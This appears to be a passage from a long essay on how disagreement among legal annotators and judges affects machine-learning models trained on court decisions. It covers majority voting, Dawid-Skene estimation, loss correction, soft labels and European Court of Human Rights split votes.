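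According to the third expert, 43 percent of the disputes involved passages that only stated facts or a party's claims. It can be hard to tell whether a passage states facts or applies law. One article lets a party refuse to perform a contract if the other side's failure is serious enough. A court wrote that a company had not proved it was permanently without electricity, so its complete refusal to perform was not justified. The first expert answered no, but the other two thought the court had applied the test of seriousness. In another dispute, a court used the Civil Code's phrase for incomplete written proof in a consumer credit case. The second expert thought the court was applying the Code, but the other two answered no because consumer credit has its own rules of proof.

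Floro and colleagues then trained models on the final labels. Among pairs with the final label "no", their best combination of models wrongly reported an implicit citation in 14.3 percent of disputed pairs and 8.4 percent of the others. The difference was statistically significant for the combination and for seven of the nine individual models. Disputed pairs accounted for 45 of the combination's 66 false positives (68 percent), but about 56 percent would be expected by chance, because disputed pairs made up 314 of the 565 pairs with the final label "no".

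Still, the paper's title is too strong. The combination was right on 77 percent of all pairs, which implies that it missed about 170 of the 450 implicit citations. At most 25 of those misses can be disputed pairs, because the third expert answered "yes" to only 25 disputed pairs. Counting both misses and false positives, the combination was wrong on at most 21 percent of the disputed pairs and at least 24 percent of the agreed ones. Nearly all the disputed pairs had the final label "no", so a model that tended to predict "no" could score well on them even if people found them hard.

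Floro and colleagues suggest that the disputes may reflect the open texture of legal terms, which have clear cases at the center and doubtful ones at the edge. They add that their data don't prove this.

### Hate speech under three national laws

Korre and colleagues asked three people with legal training whether each of 100 hateful tweets about immigrants or women could be prosecuted under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The average kappa was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law. All three agreed on 52 tweets under Greek law and on 67 under each of the other two.

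Under each law, 25 percent of the answers were "prosecutable", so label imbalance does not explain the gap in agreement between Greece and Italy. The Greek statute may be harder to apply, but the annotators also worked from English translations and had different backgrounds: a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law. With only three annotators, one person's misunderstanding of Greek law could account for much of the gap.

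The annotators found it hardest to tell whether a tweet could incite violence. Two saw no clear racial motive in "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". The third considered it prosecutable because of its timing and its reference to the wall on the U.S.–Mexico border. Korre and colleagues don't treat either view as an error, because the instructions didn't say whether to consider the political background. They preserved the disagreement by sorting the tweets into four classes by the number of votes for prosecution, which amounts to a simple soft label.

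They also cite a German project by Frederike Zufall and colleagues that divided the legal question into parts. Its annotators agreed more on the parts than on the legal conclusion, with kappas of 0.52 to 0.70 on which group a post targeted and what conduct it involved, but 0.33 to 0.43 on whether the post was punishable.

### Decisive facts in human-rights cases

Lawyers can also disagree about which facts matter. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) gave two human-rights experts the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article an applicant invoked, the experts predicted whether the Court would find a violation and highlighted the facts that supported their prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs.

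The average kappa for the highlighted words was 0.24, and the highest for any pair was 0.56. One expert highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373, in case descriptions averaging 2,764 words. A model trained to base its predictions on one expert's highlights would often rely on facts that the other considered unimportant.

Xu and colleagues sorted the possible sources of disagreement into six groups, three in the material and three in the annotators. They tested some of them by comparing the average kappa across kinds of case.

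| Source | Example | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the law | The Convention's abstract wording allows several readings | Kappa 0.34 if the judges had split, 0.22 if they were unanimous |
| The way the text was written | Court staff describe the facts at length or repeat them | Lower kappa in cases with more paragraphs (correlation −0.27) |
| Missing context | The annotators don't know exactly what the applicant complained of | Kappa 0.09 for complaints missing from the Court's database, 0.28 for others |
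| Noise | Careless marking or awkward software | Not tested |
| Subjectivity | Different opinions, training or knowledge of the case | No clear effect from one expert alone knowing the case |
| Change over time | An annotator changes her mind, or the case law develops | Not tested |

The largest difference came from missing context. The Court's database often lists only the main complaint, and the experts said they read a case differently depending on whether a complaint was the main one or a side issue. They also agreed less on the right to a fair trial (0.15, compared with 0.26 for other articles), which has many parts that the annotation scheme didn't distinguish. Much of the disagreement might therefore disappear if the experts had a more precise question. The tests can't establish this, because they rely on only two experts and several pairs often come from the same case.

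### Slips, unclear guidelines and differences of interpretation

An annotator who has made a slip will usually correct it when she looks again. In the EU study, the students' own revisions raised alpha for prohibitions from 0.49 to 0.71, so slips probably explain a good part of the original disagreement. For rights, alpha fell slightly after the revisions, which suggests that the disagreement had a different cause.

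Careful annotators can disagree when the guidelines are unclear. Students following the EU guidelines had to mark references to documents that "can be considered 'law'". One student counted technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and another did not. A sentence in the guidelines would have settled this. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four law students classified the style of reasoning in paragraphs of Supreme Court opinions. Their agreement rose after the team gave them a chart that broke the decision into smaller questions, but they still disagreed on some paragraphs, with a final alpha of 0.63.

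The remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference of interpretation, as with the provision that could give member states a duty or a power. But a project leader can also remove such a difference by writing a guideline. If the instructions said that "Member States shall establish" always expresses a duty, the students would agree more, although the legislation would be no clearer. In Kaplow's terms, the leader would have replaced a standard with a rule.

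In *Annotators-in-the-loop*, Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023) objected to letting a senior annotator erase disagreement and instead had nine practicing Italian lawyers negotiate the guidelines as a group. They cite an experiment outside law in which pairs of annotators wrote guidelines together. Agreement improved within each pair but was far lower between people from different pairs. Annotators who work together can thus develop conventions that outsiders would not follow.

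### Annotators and judges

A judge's ruling decides the parties' dispute and may bind later courts, so it can change which label is correct in the next case. An annotator's label has no such authority, so an annotator who misreads a statute has simply mislabeled it.

Annotators also hear no opposing lawyers and usually don't have to give reasons. Without reasons, a researcher may be unable to tell a slip from a considered view. Even when two experts highlight the same facts, they may do so for different reasons, and Xu and colleagues suggest asking for written explanations. But annotators can label separately, without the pressure to agree with colleagues that affects votes on an appeal panel.

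Judges may not agree more often than annotators. Norris's estimates for equally lenient Canadian judges in refugee cases correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.35, close to the French experts' 0.33. The votes of Justices Thomas and Ginsburg correspond to a kappa of about 0.25. These cases may have been harder than many annotation tasks, so the figures don't show whether argument and written reasons reduce disagreement.

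Annotators' agreement also cannot substitute for judges' agreement on the same case. Xu and colleagues expected their experts to agree less on cases where the Strasbourg judges had split, but the experts agreed more. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled since those judgments. Alternatively, the judges may have disagreed about how to weigh facts that everyone recognized as important. A developer who used the experts' highlights to select easy cases would have included some that divided the Court.

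## Disagreement as noise around a right answer

The argument for treating judicial disagreement as noise assumes that every case, including that of the man with the leaflets, has a correct outcome, and that judges find it more often than not. It also assumes that judges err independently, so a second judge usually won't repeat the first one's mistake. If these assumptions hold, a developer can recover the correct outcomes by combining enough decisions, or by knowing how often judges err and correcting for it. A model could then apply "well-founded fear" more accurately than the judges whose decisions it learned from.

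### The assumptions

Judges usually write their opinions as if the law required the result. Steging and Zbiegień recount the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that even a hard case has a right answer in principle, which a judge can find by interpreting the law properly. A developer could assume only that most cases have a right answer, and apply noise methods only to those. But she would have to know which cases they are, and she couldn't tell from a split in the data whether some judges erred or the law allowed both outcomes.

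Judges also have to be right more often than wrong on every kind of case, not just on average. If they decide 95 percent of activists' claims correctly but only 40 percent of converts' claims, a court that hears equal numbers of both is right 67.5 percent of the time, but most of its labels for converts are wrong. The Canadian judges in Norris's study agreed more often than they would have by chance, so they were responding to something in the claims, but their agreement could have come from a shared misconception as well as from the claims' real strength.

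The most doubtful assumption is that judges err independently. Judges on one court read the same precedents and the same government reports on conditions abroad, and they often attend the same training. If a report wrongly describes a country as safe, all of them may deny valid claims from that country.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. If three judges decide the same case independently and each errs 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

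$$3\times 0.2^2\times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104.$$

If judges err independently, each 20 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4 percent of the time, and a majority vote of seven is wrong 3.3 percent of the time. Voting raises the error rate in cases that most judges get wrong. If each judge errs 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

Shared mistakes limit what voting can achieve. Suppose that all the judges get the same 10 percent of cases wrong because of a false belief they share, and that each errs independently in one ninth of the remaining cases. Each judge's error rate is still 20 percent, but a majority of three is now wrong in 13.1 percent of cases. Adding more judges cannot bring that below 10 percent.

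Judges rarely vote on the same case independently of one another. Appeal judges confer before they vote. The sentencing councils in Chicago and Brooklyn were an exception, because their judges recommended sentences separately.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives careful and careless judges equal weight. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method instead estimates each annotator's (here, each judge's) error rates together with the correct labels. As Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) explain in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, the usual procedure first takes the majority vote in each case as a provisional answer. It then counts how often each judge departed from those answers, separately for grants and denials. It uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates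 stop changing.

Let $q_k$ be the share of cases whose correct answer is $k$, and let $\pi^{(j)}_{k,z}$ be the probability that judge $j$ gives answer $z$ when the correct one is $k$. The votes $z_1, z_2, \dots$ in a case then give

$$P(y=k\mid z_1,z_2,\dots)\;\propto\; q_k\prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,z_j}.$$

For example, suppose that half of all claims are good, that Judge A errs 5 percent of the time, and that Judges B and C each err 40 percent of the time. A would grant a claim that B and C would deny. The probability that a claim is good and receives these votes is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076. The probability that it is bad and receives them is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. Given these votes, the probability that the claim is good is therefore 0.076/(0.076 + 0.009), or 89 percent, although a majority vote would record a denial.

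*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method in simulations with three, five or seven votes per item. The method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, which is closer to the situation in a court. The simulated votes were independent, so the gain could be smaller on a real bench. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is, so it can account for claims on which even good judges are close to guessing.

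The procedure fails when each case has only one label. The majority vote is then the judge's own decision, so she never departs from it, and Khetan and colleagues point out that the method rates every annotator as perfect. Even two labels per case may not be enough without a set of reference labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had two AI classifiers label each item and started the procedure from 400 reference labels made by people, but no court has such a set.

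Khetan and colleagues propose a way around this. They train a model on the raw labels, estimate each annotator's error rates from how often the annotator disagrees with the model, and retrain the model using those rates. Court data suit this method in some ways, since they often name the judge, each judge decides many cases, and many courts assign cases at random. Khetan and colleagues also show that, on a fixed budget, labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples several times, provided the annotators are good enough.

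But they assume that some model of the chosen type could derive the correct label from the recorded facts, and a file may omit what made an applicant's testimony convincing. The model also learns what counts as a good decision from the judges it is supposed to evaluate. If nine judges wrongly deny a kind of claim and a tenth rightly grants it, the model will learn to deny it and the method will rate the tenth judge as unreliable.

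### Loss correction

A model's loss is the penalty it incurs in training when its prediction misses the label. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, adjust the loss for known flip rates, the probabilities that a correct label of one kind gets recorded as another. Let $a$ be the share of good claims that judges deny and $b$ the share of bad claims that they grant. If the model thinks that a claim is good with probability $p$, it should expect a recorded grant with probability

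$$p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b.$$

Training compares this figure, rather than $p$, with the recorded label, a method Patrini and colleagues call forward correction. The model can therefore assign a high probability to a claim being good while still predicting some chance that a judge denied it.

A court might deny 20 percent of good claims and grant 10 percent of bad ones. If it granted 46 percent of a group of claims that look alike on paper, an uncorrected model would predict a denial for such claims, because fewer than half were granted. Solving the formula for $p$, the share that deserved a grant, gives (0.46 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or about 51 percent, so a corrected model would predict a grant.

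Backward correction changes the penalties instead. In the same court, the loss for a recorded grant would be 1.29 times the usual loss for a grant minus 0.29 times the usual loss for a denial. The corrected loss, averaged over the judges' errors, equals the loss on correct labels. The weights are again divided by 1 − *a* − *b*, so they become very large and unstable if judges are close to guessing. Forward correction did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments, where the main obstacle was estimating the flip rates.

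### Flip rates that outcomes cannot reveal

The recorded outcomes of a court don't determine its flip rates. The two invented courts below have the same grant rate.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that deserve a grant (%) | 30 | 20 |
| Good claims refused (%) | 20 | 5 |
| Bad claims granted (%) | 10 | 15 |
| Grant rate (%) | 24 + 7 = 31 | 19 + 12 = 31 |
| Wrong refusals per 100 claims | 6 | 1 |
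| Wrong grants per 100 claims | 7 | 12 |

A court where 31 percent of claims deserve a grant and no judge ever errs would also have a 31 percent grant rate. The choice of flip rates affects loss correction. With Court 2's flip rates, the corrected grant rate for the group of claims with 46 percent recorded grants is 39 percent rather than 51 percent, so the model would predict a denial instead of a grant.

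More cases would only make the 31 percent figure more precise. Comparing judges doesn't help either, because each new judge adds one observed grant rate and two unknown error rates. Fischman's method therefore gives only a minimum error rate for each assumed share of indeterminate cases.

Several independent labels per case would help. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) show in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that yes-or-no labels require at least three. In the simplest case, all judges have the same two error rates, so there are three unknowns: those two rates and the share of good claims. A single vote per case provides only one figure, while three votes provide three, the shares of cases with no, one and two votes for a grant. The share with three votes follows from the others.

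Even then, one must assume that judges are right more often than wrong, because the votes would look the same if every correct answer were reversed and judges were usually wrong. The labels must also be independent once the correct answer is fixed. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves, for data in which each item carries several labels, that three noisy labels are not enough without this independence. The three votes of an appeal panel therefore don't meet the requirement, because they are not independent.

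Two shortcuts require no extra labels. Patrini and colleagues estimate flip rates from "perfect examples", cases whose correct label is certain. If everyone accepts that an applicant with a prison record and torture scars deserves asylum, and judges deny 5 percent of such claims, then $a$ is 5 percent. This works only if judges err equally often on all good claims. They probably err less on obvious claims, so this shortcut would make the labels on close cases look too reliable.

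Nguyen and colleagues instead borrow labels from similar cases, as if the judges in those cases had also voted on this one. The borrowed votes would often come from judges who had not conferred about either case. But two claims that a computer rates as similar may differ in one decisive fact, such as a missed filing deadline. Borrowing labels also would not correct a mistake that all the judges share.

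### Ignoring the noise

Correcting for label errors may matter less than these methods suggest. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a much better worst-case result than training as if every label were correct. If there are two possible labels, random errors don't change which one is most common until half of the labels are wrong; if there are ten, the threshold is 90 percent.

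Large models can memorize wrong labels, so Zhu and colleagues convert each image into features with a model trained without the noisy labels, then fit a simple classifier. On a set of photographs of which people had mislabeled 40 percent, this classifier was still right on 95.7 percent of the test images.

The same theory implies that no method can reliably find the correct label from the recorded labels alone when the most common recorded label is wrong. A developer with enough cases hardly needs to correct the labels if most judges decide a kind of claim correctly, but she needs outside information, such as reliable flip rates, if most get it wrong.

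Good average results may not reassure an individual applicant either. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that standard methods for clinical prediction can perform well overall while exposing individuals to a "lottery of mistakes". Which people the model gets wrong can depend on which training labels happened to be wrong. The risk is greatest for cases with unusual facts, where the only training example may be a mistaken decision.

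### Removing suspect labels

A developer can also look for labels that seem wrong and recheck or drop them. For *LAMUS*, a corpus of sentences from U.S. court decisions, the compilers had a GPT model flag labels that differed from its own, and people then reread each flagged sentence in its full context. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) uses several language models to find mistakes in existing benchmarks. According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), studies suggest that roughly 5 percent of labels in real-world data sets are wrong. Many of these data sets consist of photographs or handwritten digits, where a second look usually shows which label is right.

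Some errors in judgments are also easy to check. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered Chinese criminal judgments, for example by changing the charge or setting a fine or prison term outside the legal limits. They asked 14 language models to find the mistakes. The best models distinguished altered from unaltered judgments with about 92 percent accuracy, but none supplied the right correction more than 74 percent of the time.

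Most of the planted errors broke a fixed rule, so the results provide little evidence about errors in applying a standard. The benchmark also counts the original judgments as correct, although the judges who wrote them may have erred.

When judges apply a standard, a suspect label is usually an unusual decision rather than an error. If a court's judges grant 60 percent of a certain kind of claim, a filter that drops every decision against the majority leaves a data set in which all such claims succeed. Rechecking those decisions instead would require a referee who has heard the testimony and has a better claim to be right than the judge.

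### Experiments with degraded labels

Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Machine Learning in the Legal Domain*, measured how much damage wrong labels do in legal data. They used 6,153 sentences from U.S. decisions on veterans' benefits, 9,380 from the Supreme Court of India and 880 that mention one vague statutory phrase. In the first two sets, the labels describe a sentence's role, such as stating evidence or citing a precedent. In the third, they rate how useful the sentence is for explaining the phrase. The researchers replaced a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged.

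Performance stayed stable until about 70 percent of the labels were wrong when they chose the wrong labels at random, but it clearly fell at about 25 percent when they always replaced a given label with the same wrong one. The veterans' data have six labels, which helps explain the difference. With 70 percent random errors, 30 percent of evidence sentences still have the right label, and each of the five wrong labels appears on only 14 percent. If the errors were consistent, one wrong label would appear on all 70 percent.

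The 70 percent figure does not carry over to grants and denials, where the limit for random errors is 50 percent.

Later work supports this. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to choose among fixed options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Trained on correct labels, it was right 86.9 percent of the time. Random errors in 10 percent of the labels had no detectable effect, and random errors in 20 percent lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. When the wrong label was instead the option most easily confused with the right one, errors in 20 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. These are single training runs on artificial messages, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. Judges' errors in close cases are probably more like these confusions between similar options than like random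 errors.

Steging and Zbiegień tested models on real court outcomes, treating the European Court's Grand Chamber decisions as the correct answers. They scored predictions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the Grand Chamber test, models trained on 1,376 Chamber cases with the recorded labels scored −0.05, while models trained on 116 Grand Chamber cases scored 0.19. On Chamber cases, the Chamber-trained models did better, scoring 0.14 against 0.00. The Chambers' labels could be noisy versions of what the Grand Chamber would decide, or the two bodies could hear different kinds of case. The difference could also be luck, since there were only 34 Grand Chamber test cases.

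### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Wrong labels in the test set hide a model's real accuracy. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a model that is always right will score only $1-e$. In both invented courts, 13 of every 100 labels are wrong, so a perfect model would score 87 percent. A model with true accuracy $A$, whose mistakes are unrelated to the judges', would score

$$A(1-e)+(1-A)\,e,$$

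which is about 80 percent if $A$ is 90 percent. A developer who sees 80 percent might think that the model has much more to learn from these labels than it does.

A score above the ceiling can be a bad sign. Suppose that judges wrongly deny every claim from one group, which brings 10 percent of the claims, and decide all others correctly. Measured against the judges' decisions, a model that is always right scores 90 percent, while one that also denies all the group's claims scores 100 percent. A developer who chose the model with the higher score would choose the one that repeats the judges' error. Only a test set with corrected labels would show the difference, and nobody has one for a standard such as "well-founded fear".

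### Minority decisions, appeals and legal change

The main objection to these methods is that they correct towards the majority, and the minority may be right. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to items that people had labeled "safe" or "unsafe". By the model's estimates, annotators recognized safe items only 50 to 61 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The paper attributes these low figures to legitimate disagreement that the model treated as incompetence. It concedes that anyone who believes each item has a single true label could say the model worked correctly. The votes can't show which view is right, because the model used to analyze them assumes that such a label exists.

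Defenders of the noise reading can reply that courts can find errors without counting votes. On appeal, other judges examine the decision after lawyers have argued about what was wrong with it. In China, as Li and colleagues describe, prosecutors may also review final judgments and ask for a retrial.

These checks cover few cases, and those cases are not a random sample. Suppose the losing side appeals 20 of 100 decisions and the higher court reverses five. Even if the higher court is always right, 80 decisions remain unchecked, so anywhere from 5 to 85 percent of the original decisions could be wrong. Reversals are more useful for finding patterns. If they are concentrated among converts' claims, the judges may share a mistake about converts. Comparing those judges with one another would not have revealed it, and appeals may also miss it if the appeal judges share it.

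A later ruling sometimes provides a check on the label from a split decision. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy by five votes to four. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), it overruled that decision and said *Bowers* had been wrong when it was decided. By the Court's later account, the majority vote in 1986 gave the wrong label and the four dissenters were right.

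Earlier decisions may have been correct under the law of their time, so a change in the law does not always mean they were mistaken. A new ruling may correct an error or just reflect the appointment of new judges.

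## Disagreement as a distribution of judgments

A developer who can't tell which judges got a case right can instead train a model to predict how judges divide. For the man with the leaflets, the correct prediction is the share of competent judges who would grant his claim. The developer doesn't need to know the correct outcome, or even assume that there is one.

### From error to an end in itself

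This view comes from language technology. In October 2025, Xu and Plank traced its history in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. Before the 1990s, experts labeled data for narrow tasks, and researchers treated disagreement as error. Once researchers began collecting labels from large numbers of ordinary people, disagreement became more common, and some researchers came to see it as a signal that could improve a model. Xu and Plank argue that developers should now preserve disagreement as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the variety of human values.

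One of its examples comes from a test of everyday inference. A hundred people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether a second statement, that advances in electronics come in waves, follows from the first. Eighty-two said it follows, 17 said it might or might not be true, and one said it contradicts the first statement. They differed over how electronics relates to technological advances in general. A majority label would record only that the second statement follows.

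The argument from human values is weaker for courts, because judges are supposed to apply the law rather than express their own values. But a developer can find judicial disagreement useful without valuing it for its own sake. A lawyer advising the man with the leaflets would want to know whether nine in ten judges would grant his claim or only five in ten.

### Log loss and the share of judges

A model can learn this share even if every case has only one label. Suppose that a court assigns claims at random to seven judges with equal caseloads, and that a share $s$ of them would grant a particular kind of claim. The recorded label is then a grant with probability $s$ and a denial with probability $1-s$. If the model predicts a grant with probability $q$, its log loss is $-\log q$ when the label is a grant and $-\log(1-q)$ when it is a denial, so confident mistakes cost the most. Over many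 such claims, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -s\log q-(1-s)\log(1-q).$$

Its slope is

$$L'(q) = -\frac{s}{q}+\frac{1-s}{1-q},$$

which is negative when $q$ is below $s$, zero when they are equal and positive when $q$ is above $s$. The loss is therefore lowest at $q=s$. If four of the seven judges would grant the claim, the model learns 4/7, or 0.57, although every recorded label was either 1 or 0. Its average loss is then 0.68, compared with 1.05 if it predicted 0.9.

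*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the same equivalence for any number of outcomes. Training on one label drawn at random from the annotators' votes has the same expected loss as training on the full distribution of votes. Expected squared error is also lowest when the prediction is $s$. The expected absolute difference between the prediction and the label is instead lowest at a prediction of 1 whenever more than half of the judges would grant, so training on it would teach the model only the majority's answer.

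No court hears the same claim thousands of times, so the model has to pool claims that look alike in the records. A prediction of 0.57 might mean that four of seven judges would grant each of these claims. It might also mean that all seven judges would grant the same 57 percent of them because of something the records omit, such as how convincingly the applicant testified. The loss is the same in both situations, so the model's output is the share of judges who would grant a claim only if the records contain what the judges relied on.

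A model can also memorize the single label instead of learning the share. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this with photographs that many people had labeled. When they drew a new label for each photograph on every pass through the data, the log loss against the full set of votes was 0.50. When they kept each label for 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.67, close to the 0.73 for models trained on majority labels in their main comparison. A court's label stays the same on every pass, so a developer should limit the number of passes and check the predicted shares on new cases.

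### Soft labels and judge-specific models

If several judges vote on each case, the developer can use their vote share as a soft label. For a four-to-three vote to grant, the loss is 4/7 of the loss for a grant plus 3/7 of the loss for a denial. This loss has the same minimum as before, but it no longer depends on which judge's vote ends up in the data. Where judges are reluctant to dissent, however, the vote share is closer to 0 or 1 than it would be if they all voted according to their views.

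Another approach is to predict how each judge would vote and then average the predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested both approaches on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. Entrants predicted the distribution of labels in one track and each annotator's label in the other. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that when language models were given examples of each annotator's past labels, their averaged predictions were competitive as soft labels.

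In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) applied the judge-specific approach to 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. The Civil Code lists factors for the judge to consider but doesn't say how to weigh them. The best model trained on a single judge's rulings had an F1 score of 92.9 out of 100, compared with 82.6 for a model trained on many judges' rulings, although the single-judge models had far less training data. (F1 combines how often a model is right when it predicts an outcome with the share of that outcome's actual cases it finds.)

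This comparison favors the single-judge approach because it measures the best of many models against one general model. The courts chose the mother in 67 percent of the rulings, and a judge who nearly always does so is also easy to predict. The judges sat in different courts, so some of the differences between them may come from differences in their local cases.

A model can predict individual judges' votes without learning the law. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an earlier model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that predicted a U.S. Supreme Court justice's vote from the other eight votes in the case and all nine justices' past votes. It was right 83 percent of the time without any information about the content of the case.

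### Measuring fit to the votes

The simplest measure of fit is the gap between the predicted and actual vote shares. If a model predicts a violation with probability 0.90 and four of seven judges find one, the gap is 0.33. For ordered outcomes, Leonardelli and colleagues' competition used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. If every judge would impose a two-year prison term, predicting three years is then a smaller error than predicting ten.

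A model can also correctly predict how divided the judges are but be wrong about which side most of them take. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both the gap between the predicted and actual shares and the correlation between the predicted and actual amounts of disagreement. A model that predicts a share of 0.8 when the true share is 0.2 gets the amount of disagreement exactly right, but the gap between the shares is 0.6.

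The usual test of calibration, which checks whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies, can penalize a perfect prediction. Suppose that four of seven judges would grant each of 100 claims, and the model predicts a 0.57 probability of a grant for each. The majority label is "grant" for all 100, so the model is right 100 percent of the time with 57 percent confidence. The test reports an error of 43 percentage points, although the model predicted every vote share correctly. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) calls calibration to majority labels ill-posed for this reason.

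### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues tested soft labels on real judges' votes in *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024). They collected votes from about 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases and paired each case with the articles the applicant invoked, which gave 17,604 pairs. The judges split on about 7 percent of these pairs. In around 60 percent of the split votes in seven-judge Chambers, only one judge dissented.

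They trained a language model on cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. The table shows the average of three training runs. The score is F1 averaged over the articles, and the gap to the votes is in percentage points.

| Training method | Score, unanimous | Score, split | Gap, unanimous | Gap, split | Gap, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 69.3 | 53.7 | 25.1 | 41.0 | 26.2 |
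| Soft labels | 67.3 | 46.2 | 24.7 | 40.7 | 25.8 |
| Hard labels, then temperature scaling | 69.3 | 53.7 | 37.2 | 28.3 | 36.6 |

The model did worse on cases that had split the judges, but among these, cases with closer votes were not noticeably harder for the model. Soft labels reduced the overall gap only from 26.2 to 25.8 points and lowered the score on split cases.

Soft labels could not have helped much, because only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs were split. A single dissent among seven judges moves the label by 14 points. If all the split votes came from seven-judge Chambers, switching to soft labels would have changed the average training label by less than 2 points.

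The test set contained only 112 split pairs, about 11 for each of the ten articles, so the fall in the score on split cases may be due to chance. On the validation set, which had 135 split pairs, soft labels raised the score on split cases from 42.2 to 44.5 and reduced the gap from 40.9 to 35.4 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may also have settled between the training and test periods, so that questions that once divided the judges no longer did.

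Temperature scaling, applied after training, makes all of a model's predictions less confident. With the strength used here, a prediction of 95 percent becomes about 63 percent. That is closer to a four-to-three vote but further from a unanimous one, so the gap shrank for split cases and grew for the rest. A model that always predicted 50 percent would miss the split Chamber votes by an average of 24 to 30 points, less than either model without scaling. A small gap on split cases therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can identify them.

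### Language models as predictors of disagreement

Ni and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps language models predict how people will disagree about hate speech, emotions in online comments and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step usually helped. But on the most divided items, models trained to reason using problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, beat the chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. In a sample that Ni and colleagues read, these models' reasoning was mostly based on the assumption that everyone would follow the annotation guidelines in the same way.

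Without example items, the reasoning models missed the vote shares on these divided items by 22 to 26 points on average. Always predicting 50 percent would have missed by at most 17 points, because Ni and colleagues had chosen items on which at least a third of the annotators were in the minority. Small models trained on thousands of human labels often did better than the language models, including on randomly chosen items. The experiment used DeepSeek models from early 2025, so newer models may do better. Leonardelli and colleagues report that in their competition, generating several answers and keeping the best-rated one, a method that works in mathematics, didn't transfer well to predicting disagreement.

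Developers may be able to improve a model's fit to the distribution of judgments without retraining it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people consider cyberbullying messages, found that a 12-parameter adjustment after training recovered most of the label distribution. Training on the distributions as well reduced one measure of the remaining error only from 0.233 to 0.228. However, fitting the adjustment required several labels per message, and most trial courts can't supply several labels per case.

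*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on legal questions that had divided judges. Two of the models sided with the court slightly more than half the time, and the models agreed more with each other than with the court. Averaging several models is therefore a poor substitute for polling several judges.

Zheng and colleagues gave ten newer models the facts and the disputed question from 110 split U.S. Supreme Court cases. Without information about a judge, the models matched the Court's majority about 91 percent of the time. They may have memorized some outcomes, since the cases date from 2005 to 2025. Zheng and colleagues then added a profile of one justice's legal philosophy, drawn from past opinions, but withheld the name. They tested each case with the author of the Court's opinion and the author of the dissent, so a model that ignored the profile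 would be right half the time. With the profiles, the models were right 61.7 percent of the time, and the best reached 71.2 percent. They predicted 83 percent of the majority authors' answers but only 41 percent of the dissenters', and most of the models missed more than half of the dissents.

### Errors, appointments and dissents

A distribution of real votes includes the judges' mistakes and prejudices. If three of ten judges deny all converts' claims because they dislike converts, a model will learn that a strong claim from a convert has a 70 percent chance of success. That correctly predicts what the court will do, but it is a poor account of what a "well-founded fear" is. Defenders can answer that they want the distribution of *competent* judgments, which excludes decisions made for invalid reasons. But then someone has to decide which reasons are invalid, which is part of the problem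 this approach was supposed to avoid.

The distribution also depends on who appointed the judges. In the hypothetical court with one lenient and one strict judge, firing the lenient judge lowered the model's predicted grant rate from 50 to 10 percent, although the legal standard did not change.

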